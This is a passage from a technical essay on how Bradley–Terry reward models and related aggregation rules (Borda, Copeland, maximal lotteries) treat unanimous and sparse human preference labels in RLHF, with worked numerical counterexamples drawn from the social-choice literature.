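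If raters compared every pair equally often, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. The scores then rank responses by number of wins, which is the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the main step of this argument to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof for unlimited data.

Five raters and three responses are enough to show how this violates independence:

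| Raters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, c, b | a, b, c |
| 3 | b, a, c | b, a, c |

In the first profile, a wins seven comparisons, b wins six and c wins two. The fitted score of a is about 0.3 above b's, so the model predicts that a beats b 58% of the time, although three of the five raters prefer b. In the second profile, b has eight wins and a still has seven. The score of b is 0.41 above a's, and c's falls without limit because c loses every comparison. The fitted order of a and b flipped because two raters moved c, even though no rater changed their mind about a and b.

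No rater is a dictator under this rule. In the first profile, two raters prefer c to b and the other three prefer b to a, and the fitted scores reverse both preferences. The rule still satisfies full unanimity. If every rater ranks a above b, a beats any third response at least as often as b does and wins every comparison with b, so a has more wins than b.

The Borda count has other drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues note that it rewards broad acceptability, so a bland response can outrank one that many people love and others dislike. The ranking also depends on which responses the developer samples. In the first profile, b would beat a by three votes to two if c were absent. Each version of c in the sample adds five wins to a and only three to b, so a leads by seven to six with one version and by twelve to nine with two. This could easily happen, because language models often write the same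 answer in several slightly different ways.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The developer must choose how to measure closeness, because it can't be determined from the labels.

### When the fit overrides the only label

When raters leave comparisons blank, each response's predicted wins still equal its actual wins, but responses no longer face the same opponents equally often. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that the Borda ranking then becomes ambiguous and may differ from the Bradley–Terry ranking, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly.

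Suppose only one rater compares a and b, and prefers a. Other raters prefer c to a in 10 of 11 comparisons, and b to c in 10 of 11. In the fitted scores, c is 1.53 above a and b is 1.53 above c, so b is 3.06 above a. The model therefore predicts that raters would prefer b to a 95.5% of the time.

This violates respondent unanimity, although the label does reduce b's lead. Without it, the lead would be 4.61 and b's predicted share 99%. More labels for a would reduce the lead further, but it would take nine to make the scores equal. If eight raters preferred a to b and nobody disagreed, the reward model would still rank b higher.

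Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia argue in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that a fitted model shouldn't have to respect every unopposed label. In their example, a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. Even a weak form of respondent unanimity, which allows ties, would force all three scores to be equal. It seems better to put a above b. The Bradley–Terry fit does so by 4.69 and places c halfway between them, overriding both single labels.

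There is also a good argument for overriding the label in the first case. Suppose that everyone has a complete ordering and that the 10-in-11 splits match the whole population. Then 10 in 11 people prefer b to c, and 10 in 11 prefer c to a. At least nine in 11, or 82%, must hold both preferences and therefore prefer b to a. The lone rater is in the minority, and the fit correctly ranks b above a based on the other labels.

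The argument works if both of the other majorities are above 75%, because a majority must then prefer b to a, but smaller majorities don't guarantee this. Suppose raters prefer c to a in 20 of 30 comparisons and b to c in 20 of 30, and again the only rater to compare a and b prefers a. The fit predicts that b would beat a 76% of the time. But the population could be split equally between the three orderings of the Condorcet cycle, and then two-thirds of people would prefer a to b. If 30 representative raters had compared a and b too, 20 would have chosen a, and the fit would have given all three responses the same score. In that case, b comes out on top only because the developer chose to leave the comparison between a and b mostly blank.

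The three single labels that form a cycle still get equal scores, since each response has one win and one loss.

### How blanks can reverse full unanimity

Blanks can also make the fit violate full unanimity, even with free scores and raters whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Take two raters and five responses:

| Rater | Labels | Implied preferences left blank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, d and e each above a; a above b | c, d and e each above b |
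| 2 | a above b; b above each of c, d and e | a above each of c, d and e |

Both raters compared a with b and preferred a. But among the comparisons they answered with c, d and e, a lost all three of its comparisons and b won all three of its own. That leaves a with two wins and three losses, and b with three wins and two losses. The fit therefore puts b 0.58 above a and predicts that b would beat a 64% of the time.

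Adding the preferences that each rater's labels imply solves this problem. Each of c, d and e then has one win and one loss against a, and the same against b, so the unanimous preference for a over b determines how a and b are ranked.

Noothigattu and colleagues' proof shows why this works in general. They assume that a beats b more often than b beats a, and that a beats each other response more often, and loses to it less often, than b does. If the fit put a below b, swapping their scores would fit the labels better, so a's score can't be lower. The proof also works if a does only as well as b against some of the other responses.

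If every rater prefers a to b, Bradley–Terry training with free scores ranks a above b, even when raters leave some comparisons blank. This holds provided that the developer has added all implied preferences to the labels and a finite best fit exists. Any rater who ranks b above a third response then also ranks a above it, and any rater who ranks a third response above a also ranks it above b. So a does at least as well as b against every other response, and the fit can't put a below b. It can't tie them either, because raising a's score slightly and lowering b's would then reduce the loss.

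InstructGPT's contractors ranked all the responses they saw for a prompt, so their comparisons already included the implied preferences. A developer who collects isolated pairs has to add those preferences, and can do so only if the file records who gave each label. If a rater's labels contradict each other, the implied preferences may form a cycle.

Noothigattu and colleagues also identify when a finite best fit exists. Any two responses linked by comparisons must also be linked by a chain of wins in each direction. A response that never loses breaks this condition, and its score rises without limit. If two groups of responses have no comparisons between them, the labels don't determine which group should score higher. Adding 10 to every score in one group leaves the loss unchanged but can reverse every ranking between the groups. A real reward model still ranks responses across the groups,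 because it calculates scores from features that the responses share.

### When responses share features

Shared features allow a model to score responses that nobody labeled, but they also prevent it from setting each score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues found that the model can therefore contradict a preference shared by every rater, even when every rater ranks every response (*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, 2024). They study linear rewards, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, and assume that each rater's own ranking also comes from such a sum. Training only a final layer on top of a language model's fixed internal representation of each response produces a reward model of this kind.

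Their theorem shows that for every loss meeting two conditions, there are responses and raters for which the best linear fit reverses a unanimous preference. First, the loss must be strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the losing response's score rises relative to the winner's. Second, it must be able to fall below its value at equal scores. The loss used in Bradley–Terry training meets both conditions.

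A version of their counterexample has two features and two groups of raters. Two-thirds of the raters value both features equally. The rest dislike the first feature and don't care about the second. The six responses are three originals and a near-copy of each:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
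| c′ | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c. The larger group likes its gain on the second feature more than it minds the loss on the first, and the smaller group is glad to have less of the first. (Ge and colleagues print a smaller increase in the second feature, but the larger group would then prefer c. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses the larger increase, as here.)

The two groups rank a, b and c in opposite orders. If each response could be scored freely, the best fit for these three alone would score a higher than b by 0.47, and b higher than c by the same amount. A linear reward can match those gaps only if the first feature has a weight of 0.47 and the second a weight of zero. Adding the near-copies barely changes the weights, which are about 0.46 and 0.02 when fitted to all six responses. The reward model therefore lowers the score of c′ for having less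 of the first feature, adds almost nothing for the second, and ranks it below c.

The difference in scores is only about 0.004, but Halpern and colleagues warn that optimisation can magnify small differences. In the standard objective, the trained model's odds of writing one response instead of another depend on the exponential of the product of their score difference and the optimisation strength. That strength would have to be about 170 for this error to double the odds in c's favour. The example proves that training doesn't guarantee full unanimity, but a reversal between two nearly identical responses may do little harm. It would be more worrying if the responses were clearly different, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often that happens.

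### Larger models and more even data

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) investigate whether a more flexible model or better-chosen comparisons would prevent these reversals. Each voter can be a person or a principle. For example, a developer might write down principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and have each response judged separately on each one. Hollender and Kraiczy require the reward to follow a preference only if it appears in every voter's list of comparisons, so the requirement doesn't apply to a pair that even one voter left blank.

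They argue that unanimity matters more for a few principles than for a crowd of raters, because a larger crowd is less likely to agree unanimously on a comparison. An AI judge could also apply a few principles to every pair without leaving blanks.

Even with only one voter, training can reverse a preference if it limits the size of the weights. Suppose the voter cares twice as much about the second feature as about the first. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1), so the voter ranks them a, c, b. If the squared weights must add up to 1, the best-fitting weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, which put c below b. This happens because a differs from b and c much more than they differ from each other, so the comparisons with a largely determine the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between voters can create the same kind of limit indirectly, because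 training then penalizes large scores.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Bradley–Terry training can violate full unanimity even with polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree. In their construction, two-thirds of the voters care only about the first feature and one-third only about the second. The two groups disagree on every pair except one, where the better response has slightly more of both features.

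Among the other responses, those with more of the first feature mostly have much less of the second. A reward that gives both features negative weight can therefore still match the majority's preferences on those responses, and it fits the data best. But it ranks the one unanimous pair backwards, because it penalises the better response for having more of what each group wants.

The construction needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In each case, the model is fixed first, and the dataset is then chosen so that full unanimity fails. If the dataset is fixed first and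 every pair is labeled, a flexible enough model can give each response any score, so full unanimity holds.

More flexibility can also increase a reward model's loss, however. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and a richer representation reduces it. The second comes from cycles that no scores can fit, and a richer representation can increase it by separating responses that a coarser one had merged. In experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. A larger model may therefore fit more unanimous preferences but also be trained on more majority cycles that it can't fit.

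Hollender and Kraiczy had more success when they put conditions on the data. Each comparison can be described by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. If every voter judges comparisons spread evenly over all directions, and all differences have the same length, linear rewards respect full unanimity. This holds even for directions that no finite set of labels would contain. The only other requirements are a suitable loss, such as Bradley–Terry's, and at least two voters who value the features differently.

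The proof starts with a reward that ranks some unanimous direction backwards. Turning its weights slightly towards that direction, without changing their overall size, brings them closer to what every voter wants. If the data is evenly spread, this lowers every voter's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

Evenly distributed directions are not enough if the lengths of the differences depend on direction, and Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two features. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Evening out the directions may require reweighting existing comparisons or collecting new ones.

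Blank comparisons make this harder because the theorem assumes that every voter judges every direction. If raters skip pairs in which kindness conflicts with accuracy, the missing labels leave a gap in those directions that reweighting the remaining labels can't fill.

### Comparing the assumptions

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about reward models. It assumes that each pair of responses has at most one label, as in most preference data, and proves two results. The fitted model gives the highest score to any response that beats every other one, and if the majority preferences form a complete ranking, the model reproduces that ranking.

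With free scores, both results hold because no pair has conflicting labels. Raising the score of a response that never loses always reduces the loss. If the labels contain no cycles, some ranking agrees with all of them, and spreading the scores further apart brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. This remains true when raters leave many pairs blank.

Xiao and colleagues also define a Pareto condition for incomplete data, which requires the ranking to follow a preference between two items whenever all the existing comparisons of that pair agree. This is respondent unanimity, and when each pair has only one label, the ranking must follow every label. They describe the condition as a minimal requirement that nearly all standard rules satisfy. That is true for complete orderings, but not when the labels form a cycle.

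The Bradley–Terry fit can also rank two responses in the opposite order to their only label, rather than tying them. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and d, and c and d both beat a. Each of these pairs has one label, and c and d are never compared. The fit scores b 1.06 higher than a, even though a won their only comparison. This doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues' theorems, because every response loses at least once and the majority preferences don't form a ranking.

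The published results differ mainly in what they assume about scores and labels:

| Source | Scores | Labels | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and colleagues | Free | Every pair, equally often | Full unanimity | Holds |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Free | Any pattern | If a does better than b against every response, a is not below b | Holds |
| Xiao and colleagues | Free | At most one per pair | A response that beats all others comes first | Holds |
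| Ge and colleagues | Linear | Every pair | Full unanimity | Can fail |
| Hollender and Kraiczy | Polynomials or small networks | Every pair | Full unanimity | Can fail |
| Hollender and Kraiczy | Linear | All directions evenly, with equal lengths | Full unanimity, including unlabeled directions | Holds |

Noothigattu and colleagues' condition allows blanks, but it requires a to have beaten every other response at least once, and every other response to have beaten b at least once. Few sparse datasets would meet this condition for any pair, so a developer with four labels per prompt can't rely on it.

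### Other ways to pool the labels

One common change is to replace all the labels on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. If each response's score can be set freely and every pair is labeled, training then ranks responses by their number of head-to-head wins, which is the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues recommend the change because this rule always ranks a response first if it beats every other. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already use majority labels to remove noise.

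This change can make blanks more important. In the example with 10-in-11 majorities, taking the majority on each pair leaves one label each for c over a, b over c and a over b. These labels form a cycle, so all three scores are equal. The one rater who preferred a to b now counts for as much as the 11 raters on either of the other pairs, and b loses its 3.06 lead over a.

Ge and colleagues also prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can always respect unanimous preferences. They propose a rule limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. At least one such ranking always exists, because each rater's own ranking qualifies. Among these rankings, the rule puts the response with the highest possible Copeland score first, then does the same for second place, and so on.

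That guarantee depends on complete orderings. Ge and colleagues note that their rule needs only the unanimous preferences and the majority's choice on each pair, and suggest estimating these from a sample. But samples are a poor guide to unanimity. If 5% of people prefer b to a, there is still a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen raters will all choose a. If the rule must follow every such agreement, it may also have no ranking to return, since agreements among different raters can form a cycle.

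Instead of producing a single ranking, a maximal lottery gives each response a probability, chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average. To compare two lotteries, one draws a response from each and finds the margin by which people prefer one to the other. If one response beats each of the others in a majority vote, it gets all the probability. In the Condorcet cycle, each response gets a third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes this rule for training language models, and Nash learning from human feedback approximates it by training a model against versions of itself.

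Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the lottery, because its result isn't a ranking. Halpern and colleagues also report that the lottery does better on welfare, measured by how far a rule can fall short of the best possible average utility. When raters choose almost without error, the lottery's worst case is at most about half as bad as the Borda count's.

When orderings are complete, a maximal lottery respects full unanimity. If everyone prefers a to b, the lottery gives b no probability. If b had some probability, a would do at least as well as b against every response in the lottery and strictly better against b itself. Choosing a would then beat the lottery, which is impossible because nothing beats a maximal lottery.

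With blanks, this reasoning can fail just as it does for Bradley–Terry training. If unlabeled pairs have a margin of zero in the example with two raters and five responses, the lottery gives a and b a third of the probability each, and c, d and e share the remaining third. The chatbot would then produce b a third of the time, although both raters prefer a to b. Adding the implied preferences again fixes this by reducing b's probability to zero.

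The lottery also depends on how the developer measures margins when pairs have different numbers of labels. If the developer counts only the raters who answered each pair, a's margin over b in the 10-in-11 example is 100% and the other two margins are about 82%. The lottery then gives a and b 31% each and c 38%. If the developer measures margins in votes, they are one, nine and nine, and the lottery gives a and b 47% each and c 5%. Neither calculation is obviously right. Nash learning avoids an explicit choice by training a model to predict the preference on any pair, so its predictions fill the blanks.

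*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model always picks the response with the highest Borda score, so it can't reflect a lack of consensus. The paper instead proposes population-proportional alignment, which aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size. In the simplest version, a response's probability is the share of people who rank it first. This matches the random dictatorship that Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss. If everyone prefers a to b, nobody ranks b first, so b gets zero probability.

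The number of raters who rank a response first can't be worked out from the totals for each pair, even when nobody leaves a comparison blank. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. The raters split evenly on every pair, and nobody ranks b first. If the two halves instead rank them b, c, a and a, c, b, the raters still split evenly on every pair, but half of them rank b first.

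A developer can tell these populations apart by keeping each rater's labels together, as long as each rater has compared enough pairs. A rater who has labeled only b above c might rank either a or b first. If everyone prefers a to b, b should get no probability, but a developer who assumes b is this rater's favourite would give it some.
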